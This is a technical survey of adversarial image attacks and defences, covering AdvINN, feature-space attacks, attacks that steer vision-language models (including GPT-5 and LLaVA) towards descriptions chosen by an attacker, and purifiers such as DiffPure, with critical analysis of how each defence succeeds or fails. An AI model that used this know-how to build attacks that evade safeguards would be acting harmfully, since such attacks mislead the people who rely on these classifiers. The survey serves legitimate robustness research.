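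The attacker adjusts the mask and redraws the picture until the classifier misclassifies it, which took about 15 attempts per image. The unmasked code preserves the rest of the first face, but the diffusion model also makes small changes outside the mask.

The attack made a face classifier misidentify 98.8% to 99.8% of 500 portraits, depending on the type of mask. The masks tend to cover the eyes, nose and chin, the features that identify a person, so a portrait with enough of another face transplanted may no longer show the original person. This possibility makes the success rates less impressive. Wang and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a trained network. Lower scores mean the sets are more alike. The attacked portraits scored 64 to 67, compared with 31 for unmodified ones, but FID doesn't measure whether each portrait still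 shows the same person.

Wang and colleagues tested compression and blurring on a different attack from the same paper, one that uses gradients and no second photograph. JPEG compression raised the classifier's accuracy on those images from zero to 32.8%, and Gaussian blur raised it to 14.6%. They expect latent masking to resist diffusion-based purification better, but they did not test this.

### AdvINN

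AdvINN is harder to explain. It stays within 8/255, changes the image very little and favours high frequencies, so a filter should work well against it.

The attack first splits the clean image and a target image into wavelet components, one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands each. It then lets each set of components alter the other:

c′ = c × exp(p(t)) + q(t)

t′ = t × exp(r(c′)) + s(c′)

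Here c stands for the components of the clean image, t for those of the target, and p, q, r and s for small networks. After two such rounds, the attacker converts c′ back into the attacked image and t′ into a leftover picture. Anyone with both outputs could recover both inputs.

Chen and colleagues describe this as an exchange, in which the clean image loses some of its own features and gains features of the target class. Reversibility doesn't guarantee an exchange. For example, doubling every number is reversible, but it produces larger values without removing anything elsewhere.

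For each image, the attacker adjusts the small networks over about 320 steps. The loss rewards the target class and penalises differences from the clean image. This penalty and the 8/255 limit keep the original recognisable. The penalty is twice as heavy on low-frequency differences, so a low-frequency change ends up about half as large as a high-frequency change that would help the attack equally. This is only a mild preference for high frequencies, and the low band includes everything up to half the maximum frequency.

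Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target image. The first was a natural photograph that the classifier placed in the target class with high confidence. The second was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many images towards that class. The third started as plain grey and changed during the attack, following the classifier's gradient. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, targeting the class that the network considered least likely.

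| Attack | L2 figure | FID | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 64.42 | 35.0 | 90.2% |
| AdvINN, natural photograph | 5.73 | 3.7 | 100% |
| AdvINN, universal perturbation | 5.84 | 2.9 | 100% |
| AdvINN, learned from grey | 2.66 | 1.6 | 100% |

The L2 figures are probably squared Euclidean lengths, because they are too large to be ordinary ones. A change within 8/255 on a 224 by 224 photograph has a length of at most 12.2. The changes made by the best version of AdvINN would then have a length of about 1.6, compared with 8.0 for PGD, and would alter each colour value by about one level on average. The attack also succeeded every time with a limit of 4/255, so it doesn't need the full 8/255.

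Randomised smoothing could protect against a perturbation of length 1.6. With σ = 1.0, the guarantee reaches that far when the leading class gets about 95% of the votes. That much noise makes a classifier much less accurate, but in principle the guarantee covers many AdvINN images.

The exchange step makes the attack less visible. When Chen and colleagues instead combined the clean image directly with a learned target, the L2 figure rose from 2.66 to 39.61, which makes the perturbation roughly four times as long if the figures are squared distances. Replacing the exchange step with an ordinary convolutional network raised the figure further, to 46.04. Chen and colleagues also say the exchange speeds up the search, but the direct combination took fewer steps, 272 compared with 321.

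### Why AdvINN survives some defences

Chen and colleagues passed the attacked images through JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and two versions of a learned purifier called NRP. They compared attacks at similar visual quality, using images with an FID between 2 and 16. AdvINN survived JPEG better than all its rivals. It also beat most of them against colour-depth reduction and NRP, but it did not beat SSAH, which also pushes its changes into high frequencies.

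One explanation is that features relevant to a class are harder to remove than arbitrary noise. A filter that keeps what a classifier needs to recognise frogs will also keep frog features an attacker has added. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments support it only weakly.

Perturbation strength explains part of the result. The attacker can raise the weight on fooling the classifier from 3 to 400, which makes the images more resistant to defences but the changes more visible. PGD images survived the defences better than AdvINN images, but had a much higher FID. Niu and colleagues found that JPEG compression repairs most PGD images whose pixel values have changed by only one level. The changes in AdvINN's faintest images average about one level, so its resistance to JPEG may come mostly from the stronger settings.

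The choice of target image is a bigger problem for the explanation, because the defence results come from the version that starts with a grey image and never contains a second photograph. The attack did add information about the target class, but that information came from the classifier's gradient. In that sense, every successful targeted perturbation is relevant to the class, including ordinary PGD noise. The results therefore can't show that content from a real photograph is especially hard to remove.

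Chen and colleagues made a classifier label an image of a goldfinch as "face powder". When they used a natural photograph as the target, the attacked image picked up the outlines of objects in it. The learned target changed the image so slightly that they had to magnify the changes 150 times to display them. Testing a defence against both versions at equal strength would give much stronger evidence about whether recognisable content matters.

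### Features selected to survive noise

In *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024) encode a picture of the target class and adjust its features until several classifiers still recognise the decoded picture after small disturbances. They also weaken whichever features of the clean image most influence those classifiers. They then combine the two sets of features, decode the result into a picture, and use a mask to set where that picture replaces the original pixels.

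The attack has no fixed limit on pixel changes. It keeps the first image recognisable by making the mask small and smooth, rewarding similarity to the original, and fading the altered regions. Wang and colleagues printed 100 attacked images and photographed them with a phone from 10 centimetres away. The three classifiers used to build the attack gave the chosen wrong answer 83% of the time on average, and nine other classifiers did so 44% of the time. The best competing attack reached 46% and 19%.

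Wang and colleagues also tested the attack digitally against adversarial training and DiffPure, on the classifiers they had used to build it. Its average success rate stayed above 50% under both defences. Without a defence, it had been at least 99% on two of those classifiers, so the defences helped considerably. The adversarial training lasted only five epochs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and longer training might have worked better.

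They attribute the attack's resistance to the added features being semantic. But they had already selected those features to withstand disturbance, much as Lu and colleagues had searched for stop-sign patterns that worked from many distances. A pattern that doesn't resemble anything might survive just as well if an attacker selected it the same way.

### An average of ten images as a target

Xu and Ghamisi's Mixup-Attack (*Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, 2022) averages ten photographs from different categories and uses the result only as a target. The attacker adjusts an aerial photograph until its features in a network's early layers approach those of the average. Xu and Ghamisi observed that different networks often compute similar features in these layers, so the attack should transfer well. A small second term in the loss pushes the network's answer away from the correct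 label. The attacker takes five small steps, which keep the original scene recognisable.

Using AID, a set of 10,000 aerial photographs, Xu and Ghamisi built the attack on one network and tested it on eight others. It succeeded 75.6% to 92.1% of the time, compared with 47.8% to 75.9% for an ordinary iterated gradient attack. These networks had no defences, so the results show how well the attack transfers between networks, not whether it survives filtering.

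Xu and Ghamisi added the components one at a time and measured the attack's success on another network, Inception-v3. Part of the improvement came from momentum, which carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones. UCM is a smaller set of aerial photographs. The stitched target joins strips of the ten photographs instead of averaging them.

| Components | UCM | AID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 31.7% | 56.4% |
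| Plus averaged target | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Plus averaged target and momentum | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| Plus stitched target | 43.1% | 61.3% |
| Plus stitched target and momentum | 64.3% | 76.5% |

The averaged target doubled the success rate on UCM, but on AID it added less than momentum did. Its effect may come partly from its low contrast. Averaging ten unrelated photographs reduces their contrast to about 32% (1/√10), so an attack that imitates the average's features may weaken the original's features without adding much from the other ten. The stitched target keeps full contrast, and it helped less on both datasets when used without momentum. A useful control would pull the features towards those of a single low-contrast image, or away from those of the original.

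### Giving an image another picture's meaning

Vision-language models describe images and answer questions about them. An attacker can try to make such a model describe a chosen target instead of what the image shows. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a sentence describing the target, uses an image generator to draw pictures of it, and keeps the five that best match the sentence. It then changes the original photograph, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, until the photograph's features in a CLIP model resemble those of the five pictures and the sentence. The attack matches features at several layers of the network, not just the last.

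The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with an unrelated description, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The table shows how often the model described the target.

| Model | No defence | 4-bit colour | JPEG | DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% | 27.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.7% | 74.4% | 25.1% | 18.2% |
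| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% | 11.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

JPEG prevented most of the targeted descriptions on every model except UniDiffuser, and DiffPure prevented most of them on all six. Cutting the colour depth to 4 bits helped much less. Four bits allow 16 levels, spaced 17 apart, so a shift of 8 moves nearly half of the values to the next level. Each of those values changes by 17, so the average shift stays close to 8. The rounding adds noise to the perturbation but preserves much of it.

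The attacker had not planned for any of these defences, so the figures may overstate the protection. A defended model can also give a wrong description unrelated to the target. After DiffPure, LLaVA described the target in 11.9% of cases but was wrong in some way in 37.4%.

Wang and colleagues argue that meaningful features survive these defences better than the high-frequency noise produced by Chain-of-Attack, a rival method. The evidence is mixed. After DiffPure, their SGHA-Attack produced the intended description more often than Chain-of-Attack on all six models, but it had also done so without a defence. Chain-of-Attack caused more wrong descriptions of any kind after DiffPure on every model. On LLaVA, Chain-of-Attack kept about a quarter of its original targeted success, while SGHA-Attack kept about an eighth.

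Progressive Semantic Infusion, introduced by Yao and colleagues, is an attack that redraws the original image with a diffusion model. It adds noise to the image and then removes it in steps, each time nudging part of the image towards the features of a target picture. It first compares the image with the target's main object, then gradually widens the comparison to the whole picture. To preserve the original's appearance, it stores information about the original in the noise used at each step. It sets no overall limit on how much the pixels can change.

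Yao and colleagues tested this attack on GPT-5 alongside FOA, which also uses a target picture but keeps its changes within 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o scored the similarity between the descriptions of the attacked image and the target at 0.3 or higher, a fairly lenient standard.

| Attack | No defence | Gaussian smoothing | JPEG | DiffPure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
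| Progressive Semantic Infusion | 78.6% | 61.1% | 64.9% | 34.2% |
| FOA | 75.8% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 19.7% |

Both attacks lost about 14 percentage points under JPEG compression and 17 under smoothing, so redrawing the image with a diffusion model gave no extra protection against these two filters. It did help against DiffPure, where the diffusion-based attack lost 44 points and FOA lost 56.

JPEG hurt both attacks much less than it hurt SGHA-Attack on most models. This may be because they made larger changes to the image, were tested on different models, or were scored more leniently. SGHA-Attack's success on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also rose from 20% to 79% when the limit on changes was raised from 8/255 to 16/255, although the stronger attack took three times as many steps.

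### The second image or the optimisation

F-mixup shows that a second photograph can cause errors without any gradient search. The attacks on vision-language models rely much more on optimisation, and both 2026 papers used ablations to test what each component contributed. Wang and colleagues started SGHA-Attack with only the target sentence, matched at the final layer, then added one kind of guidance at a time.

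| Guidance | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence, final layer | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Plus pictures, final layer | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Plus sentence, intermediate layers | 78.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Plus pictures, intermediate layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| All of these | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Adding pictures at the final layer helped a great deal, but matching the sentence at more layers, without any pictures, helped almost as much. Much of the gain therefore comes from giving the optimiser more to match. Pictures also seem to help in their own right, since at the intermediate layers they worked better than the sentence on all three models, especially LLaVA.

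Yao and colleagues kept the target pictures but changed how the attack used them. When they removed the gradual sequence of comparisons, the success rate on GPT-5 fell from 78.6% to 22.8%. It fell only to 75.5% when they instead removed the diffusion model and allowed pixel changes of up to 16/255. A suitable target picture is therefore not enough by itself, since how the attacker optimises towards it can change the success rate more than threefold.

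These experiments measured success without a defence, so they don't show whether a picture's recognisable content helps an attack survive filtering. Scrambling the phases of the target picture, which keeps its spectrum but destroys its appearance, would test this. Before the defences are applied, attacks using the original and scrambled targets would need to have the same perturbation size and give the classifier the same confidence in the wrong answer. If the scrambled target did just as well under JPEG and DiffPure, the recognisable content could not be protecting the attack.

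## Structured changes inside the network's feature maps

Attacks that imitate a target picture often work by changing the network's features. Some attacks appear as scattered noise in the feature maps, which show where each channel responds, but others shift a whole channel up or down or give an image the features of a different image. Some defences smooth these maps because their designers expect an attack to appear as scattered noise.

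### Scattered false activations

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared a ResNet-50's feature maps for clean photographs and for copies attacked with PGD, which could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. In a clean photograph of a digital clock, one channel in the middle of the network responded mainly to meaningful parts of the picture, but in the attacked copy, which the network labelled "space heater", it also responded across irrelevant regions. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in other photographs. They argue that each layer enlarges the disturbance until the false activations overwhelm the real ones.

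The denoiser that won the 2017 competition grew out of a measurement of this growth:

E = ‖f(altered image) − f(clean image)‖ / ‖f(clean image)‖

Here f gives the activations of a chosen layer. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* reports the average of E over 30 images. At the top layer, E was almost as high after ordinary denoising as without it, but it was much lower for images with Gaussian noise. E measures only the size of a change, so scattered activations and a uniform shift of the same size give the same value.

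Xie and colleagues could easily see the noise but found it hard to measure, especially when comparing networks, because adding a denoising block tends to change the size and distribution of all the features. They still believe the noisy appearance is real. The direct evidence for scatter is therefore a small number of pictures of feature maps. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) built on this idea by training a denoiser to restore clean feature maps. With the denoiser, the network kept 38.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but only against an attacker who didn't know about the denoiser.

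### The denoising block

Xie and colleagues' block first replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ stands for the features at position j. In the best version, called non-local means, the average covers the whole map, and learned weights set how much each position counts. The block then passes y through a learned layer W, which mixes the channels at each position, and adds the result to the original features, giving x + Wy. The direct path for x, called a skip connection, preserves detail that the averaging would lose.

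They added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network adversarially. The attacker had full access to the network, including the blocks, and tried to make it give a randomly chosen wrong answer.

| Adversarially trained network | Unmodified images | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra blocks | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

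Blocks with the learned layer but no averaging did worse than every version with averaging, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. However, the blocks helped almost as much on unmodified images as on attacked ones, so they may make adversarial training work better without removing much noise from the features.

Averaging also helped only when combined with the rest of the block. Without the learned layer, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 52.1%, slightly below that of the network with no blocks. Training failed without the skip connection.

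In another test, an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under each of the five best attacks from the 2017 competition. Accuracy was 43.1% with no blocks, 44.1% with the learned layers alone, and 46.4% with non-local averaging. Filters that smoothed only neighbouring positions scored between 43.6% and 44.4%. If the problem were mainly isolated false activations, one would expect local smoothing to do better.

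### BlurNet

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) proposes a defence against an attack that puts black and white stickers on stop signs. The stickers hardly changed the photograph's frequency spectrum, but they caused sharp spikes in the first layer's feature maps. Attack images generated using the undefended network fooled it 90% of the time. Applying a 5 by 5 blur to the photograph lowered this to 67.5%, while applying the same blur to the first-layer maps lowered it to 17.5%. Blurring the maps also cut accuracy on unaltered stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

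To recover some accuracy, Raju and Lipasti trained the first layer to be smoother. One version learned its own blur filters, another penalised differences between neighbouring activations (total variation), and a third penalised each activation's distance from its local average. The table gives each attack's success rate for the target class most favourable to the attacker. Both attacks had full access to the network, but only the adaptive one took the defence into account.

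| Defence | Accuracy on test signs | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.0% | 90% | |
| Learned 5 by 5 filter | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Local-average penalty | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation penalty | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |

The local-average penalty looked best before the attacker adapted, but the total variation penalty resisted the adaptive attack much better. The evidence is thin because the test used only 40 images, so the difference between 17.5% and 20% is a single image. The adaptive attack on the network with the total variation penalty also changed the images only about a fifth as much as the standard attack, so a stronger adaptive attack might succeed more often.

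Ordinary PGD at 8/255 always succeeded against every version of BlurNet. Raju and Lipasti expected this, because their design relies on the attack being confined to one part of the sign. Smoothing feature maps can therefore fail against small perturbations spread over the whole image, as well as against organised shifts.

### Matching another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image and an unrelated guide image, and search for an image I that solves

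minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖²

while keeping every colour value within 10 levels of the source. Here φ gives the activations of a chosen layer. Unlike AdvINN, which exchanges components between two images, this attack uses the guide only as a target. It also never mentions a label.

Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair, the source, so that its features in the last layer before the class scores would match those of the other, the guide. On average, the attack closed about 88% of the distance between the two images' features in that layer. The network gave 95 of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the source's. The pixel changes were noise-like, and people could see no trace of the guide in the altered images.

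These features also looked natural. Sabour and colleagues compared them with the features of real photographs close to the guide and found them similar on two statistical measures. Images from the earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which aims only for a wrong label, were much less similar. A defence that looks for unnatural patterns in this layer would therefore find little.

The attack replaced activations instead of adding false ones. In the fifth convolutional layer, the share of active units stayed about the same, but only 33% of the units active for either the source or the attacked image were active for both, compared with 70% for the earlier attack. Scattered false activations would have left most of the source's units active and switched on others.

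Sabour and colleagues didn't test any defences. A change of 10 levels is only just outside the usual norm ball, so adversarial training or a filter on the pixels might still stop the attack. The attack also worked less reliably on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it sometimes needed changes large enough to make the guide visible. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images, but they usually didn't give the guide's label. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues later designed a feature-matching attack specifically for targeted transfer (*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

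### Changing a channel's mean and spread

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. One common method treats the mean and spread of each feature channel as the style, and the pattern of high and low activations within the channel as the content. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) turned this method into an attack. The first layers of a standard network, VGG-19, convert the photograph into feature maps. The attacker changes each channel's mean and spread, and a decoder converts the maps back into a picture.

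An activation B in a channel with mean μ becomes

B′ = eᵗ(B − μ) + eᵐμ

The attacker uses the classifier's gradient to choose t and m separately for each channel. When any wrong answer will do, both must lie between −ln 1.5 and ln 1.5, so the spread and the mean can each grow by up to half or shrink by up to a third. When the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, each can at most double or halve. For example, if three activations are 1, 2 and 3, increasing the mean by 20% and the spread by 50% gives 0.9, 2.4 and 3.9, with the peaks in the same places.

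Changing only the means mostly altered the background and overall colour, while changing only the spreads mostly altered object shapes and relative colours. The results therefore resemble the effects of colour and texture attacks, but the attacker doesn't have to choose a property to change. In three-second comparisons, 110 participants picked the attacked image as the realistic one 41.9% of the time, averaged over several attack strengths.

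Xu and colleagues tested the attack on adversarially trained networks, including Xie and colleagues' feature-denoising network. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The "redrawn" images went through the encoder and decoder with no change to the features.

| Network | Unmodified | Redrawn | PGD | Mean and spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 77.8% | 77.4% | 41.4% | 7.1% |
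| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.0% | 84.0% | 54.0% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, specific wrong answer | 61.3% | 64.7% | 42.6% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising, any wrong answer | 61.3% | 64.0% | 12.5% | 1.3% |

Redrawing alone did little harm, so the damage came from the changes to the features. The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because PGD had already reduced accuracy to 12.5% when any wrong answer counted as a success.

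The attacked images were also much further from the originals in pixels. In the targeted ImageNet test, the L2 distance was 69 for this attack and 19 for PGD. Redrawing the images without an attack already moved them by 45, so much of the distance comes from the redrawing, which did no harm.

Xu and colleagues report that their attack moved images about as far in feature space as PGD did, or less. But before measuring the distance, they subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its spread, which cancels exactly what the attack changes. The result therefore shows that the pattern within each channel mostly survived, but the features may still have changed a lot.

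They also tested a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how the features in a late layer respond. On CIFAR-10 it caught 99.6% of PGD images but only 0.04% of their own, a smaller share than the 0.95% of unmodified images it flagged by mistake.

Training on the feature attack lowered its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 100% to 73.3%, and the hue and saturation attack's from 62.2% to 48.3%, but PGD still succeeded 92.7% of the time. Against a network trained on PGD, the feature attack succeeded 94.0% of the time and PGD 44.2%. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* reports that fine-tuning on worst-case channel statistics made networks more robust to unseen styles and image corruptions. This is encouraging, but unseen styles and corruptions are a different test from an attack.

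### What averaging removes

Suppose an attack adds an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each activation in a channel. A plain average over 9 positions reduces the error's standard deviation to 1/3, and one over a 28-by-28 map reduces it to 1/28.

Now suppose the attack adds the same amount b to every activation in the channel. If the weights sum to one,

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ + b) = yᵢ + b

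and the whole offset survives. If the attack multiplies every activation by a, the average is ayᵢ, so the rescaling survives too. Xu and colleagues' formula combines the two:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼB′ⱼ = eᵗ(yᵢ − μ) + eᵐμ

The output is the same as if the attacker had changed the averaged map directly, so averaging doesn't undo any of the attack, however many positions it covers. Offsets also leave the two BlurNet penalties unchanged, because adding a constant to a channel changes neither the differences between neighbours nor any activation's distance from its local average.

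In non-local means the weights depend on the features, so an attack can change the weights as well. But as long as the weights sum to one, the average still passes on the full offset. Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler version whose weights don't sum to one. In that version, doubling every feature multiplies the averaging step's output by eight, so the step amplifies a rescaling of the features.

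Averaging doesn't completely remove scattered false activations either. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so false activations tend to be positive and don't cancel out. A 3 by 3 average turns one false activation of 9 into nine activations of 1. If there are enough false activations, the result is close to a constant offset.

Offsets are especially important at the end of a ResNet, which averages each final feature map over all positions and computes the class scores from those averages alone. Scattered changes that cancel within a channel therefore can't affect the scores. An attack has to change the channel averages by the last layer, whatever it looks like in earlier layers.

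*CIFS* (2021) describes measurements of these averages for each class of CIFAR-10 images, with and without PGD. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022) reports that in an ordinary ResNet-18, clean images mainly activated channels that support the correct class, while attacked images tended to raise the activation of channels that count against it. Adversarial training brought the two patterns closer together, but many of the opposing channels, about 150 out of 512, stayed much higher for attacked images. Even an attack confined to a small norm ball therefore produces organised shifts. However, the final layer guarantees some shift of this kind whenever an attack succeeds, so the finding is little evidence about the middle layers, where Xie and colleagues saw scattered changes.

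### Testing the argument on a real defence

The argument covers only the averaging step. In Xie and colleagues' full block, an offset b (now a list with one value per channel) changes the output x + Wy by b + Wb. If the learned layer W made Wb equal to −b, the block would cancel the offset but also remove useful information from those channels. Training on PGD does not specifically encourage this, though later layers could also learn to tolerate offsets.

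Xu and colleagues' results don't show whether the denoising blocks helped, did nothing or made matters worse, because they attacked the denoising network but not the same network without its blocks. The attack also changes the means and spreads of features in VGG-19, and after those features are decoded into an image, the change in another network's features may no longer be a simple shift.

A direct test would use three adversarially trained networks: one with denoising blocks, one whose blocks have the learned layer but no averaging, and one with no extra blocks. The experimenter would add either scattered changes or constant channel offsets to the feature maps at the blocks' positions. Both kinds of change would have the same L2 norm relative to the features, and an attacker with full access would choose the most damaging change of each kind. If the protection comes from averaging, the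 first network should be more robust than the second to scattered changes but not to offsets. If it is more robust to both, the protection comes from what the network learned around the averaging step.

The same researcher could then run PGD and the mean-and-spread attack on actual images and split each channel's feature change into two parts:

total squared change = N × (change in mean)² + squared departures from that change

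where N is the number of positions. The first part measures the uniform offset and the second everything else. Its share of the total is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the overall size of a network's features, which was one of the obstacles Xie and colleagues met when they tried to measure feature noise. A rescaling would need a separate check, because it changes the spread as well as the mean and would partly count as scatter.

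## Diffusion purification and changes that already look natural

A generative model has learned what photographs look like, so it might correct shifts that averaging a feature map leaves in place. Purification uses such a model and assumes that an attacked image no longer looks natural. This assumption fails when an edit produces another plausible photograph, such as one with a green car instead of a red one.

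### How DiffPure works

To train a diffusion model, researchers add noise to photographs little by little until only noise remains, and teach a network to reverse each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built DiffPure from a diffusion model that had already gone through this training. Time t runs from 0, the untouched image, to 1, pure noise. The defender first adds noise up to a chosen time t*:

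x(t*) = √α(t*) × x + √(1 − α(t*)) × ε

Here x is the attacked image, with pixel values from −1 to 1, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number α falls from 1 to almost 0 as t grows. With the standard schedule, α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²), which gives these values:

| t* | Picture multiplied by | Standard deviation of the noise | Used by Nie and colleagues for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
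| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | CIFAR-10 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | ImageNet |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.90 | portraits |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | portraits |

The defender then runs the process backwards from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.15 takes 150 steps. At each step the network estimates the score, the direction that most quickly makes the noisy image more probable. The defender moves the image slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier receives only the final result.

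Two theorems support the design. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noise has been added up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. Nie and colleagues prove that

d/dt D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Clean and attacked images therefore become harder to tell apart as t grows. But the proof assumes nothing about attacks, so it holds equally for photographs of cars and photographs of frogs, which also turn into the same noise by t = 1. It doesn't show that the attack disappears before the object does.

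The second theorem concerns the cost of a larger t*. With high probability,

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖perturbation‖ + √(1/α(t*) − 1) × C + γ(t*) × C_s

where C is at least √(2d) for an image of d values, γ grows with t*, and C_s limits the size of the score. For a 224 by 224 photograph at t* = 0.15, the middle term alone is at least 285. Two unrelated photographs with a root-mean-square difference of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 are only 272 apart on the scale used here, so the bound leaves room for a completely different picture. It is also lowest at t* = 0, where the defender does nothing. The theorem correctly shows that noise has a price, but the case for purification rests on experiments.

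On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 91.0% to 89.0%. Accuracy under attack first rose with t*, then fell once losing image content hurt accuracy more than removing the perturbation helped.

### What the noise hides

Suppose an attacker brightens a region of 10,000 pixels by 0.1 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 13 levels out of 255. At t* = 0.15 this offset shrinks to 0.089, while the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.46. No single pixel gives the change away. Averaging the whole region, however, cuts the noise to

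0.46/√10,000 = 0.0046

and the offset stands about 19 standard deviations above it. Anyone who knew the region's original brightness could detect the change easily.

Adversarial speckle also survives the noise. A shift of 8 levels is 0.063 on this scale, and 0.056 after diffusion scales down the pixel values. Someone who knew the pattern could reverse the sign wherever the attacker lowered a value and then take the average. Over 10,000 values, the speckle would be about 12 standard deviations above the noise, and over all 150,528 values of a colour photograph, about 47.

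In general, the number of standard deviations is

√α × ‖δ‖ / √(1 − α)

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation. Its shape makes no difference, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction. A 20% blend of two photographs that differ by 0.35 has a length of about 54 on this scale. To bring it down to one standard deviation, a defender would need a t* of about 0.89, which would leave less than 2% of the car's own contrast.

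The denoising step separates speckle from pictures. Photographs rarely contain the exact pattern of an adversarial perturbation, so the model's most probable clean image leaves it out. If the model had learned only the 1/f² spectrum of photographs, denoising at t* = 0.15 would amount to a Wiener filter that kept 97% of a change at 7 cycles across the image and 10% at 112 cycles.

Because the added noise is heavy, the generative model smooths the image far more than weak speckle alone would justify, then generates new fine detail to replace what was lost.

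A trained diffusion model captures much more about images than a spectrum does, but the same logic applies. Green cars are common, so the model is unlikely to turn one red. The outcome is less clear for a blended image. Few photographs show a transparent frog across a bonnet, except perhaps as a reflection, so a good enough model could in principle assign the frog a low probability and remove it. If the model instead treats the frog as a plausible part of the scene, it may draw the frog more sharply.

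At t* = 0.5, the noise is more than three times as strong as a picture with full contrast, yet a classifier that checks for glasses was still right on 93.8% of unattacked portraits after purification. A purifier that preserves real glasses through that much noise would presumably also preserve glasses added by an attacker. Nie and colleagues point out that DiffPure works much like SDEdit, an image-editing method that can turn a rough coloured sketch into a realistic picture with the same layout. Preserving the layout is a problem when an attacker has supplied part of it.

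Researchers who design purifiers have recognised the problem. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide, on the grounds that a noisy attacked image still contains corrupted structures in which the reverse process can get stuck. This may help with speckle, but if the guide steers the result towards the attacked image's content, that includes any content the attacker added.

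### Spatial distortions

DiffPure protects against some changes that aren't additive noise. Nie and colleagues tested it on StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The table compares DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of two adversarially trained networks. The attacks on DiffPure took the purifier into account.

| Defence | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv |
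| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure did slightly better against StAdv than a network trained specifically on that attack, and it kept its protection against the other two attacks. This is good evidence that a model of natural images can help defend against perturbations outside the norm ball used in adversarial training. It is weaker evidence that such a model helps against natural-looking changes, because StAdv's small displacements can leave bent or broken edges that are rare in photographs.

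Defending against StAdv also required more noise. The best t* was 0.15, compared with 0.075 for L-infinity attacks and 0.1 for L2 attacks. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that StAdv perturbed the images most.

The DiffPure paper lists diffusion models' sensitivity to image colours as one of the method's main limitations, and says the method can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

### Purification from low to high frequencies

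*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) is a stronger challenge to the idea that purification only removes fine speckle. Amerehi and Healy split each ImageNet photograph into the magnitudes and phases of its Fourier waves. One attack multiplied the magnitudes, another shifted the phases, a third changed the pixels directly, and the rest combined these changes. They used a gradient search to look for the most damaging changes, with a penalty to keep the image close to the original.

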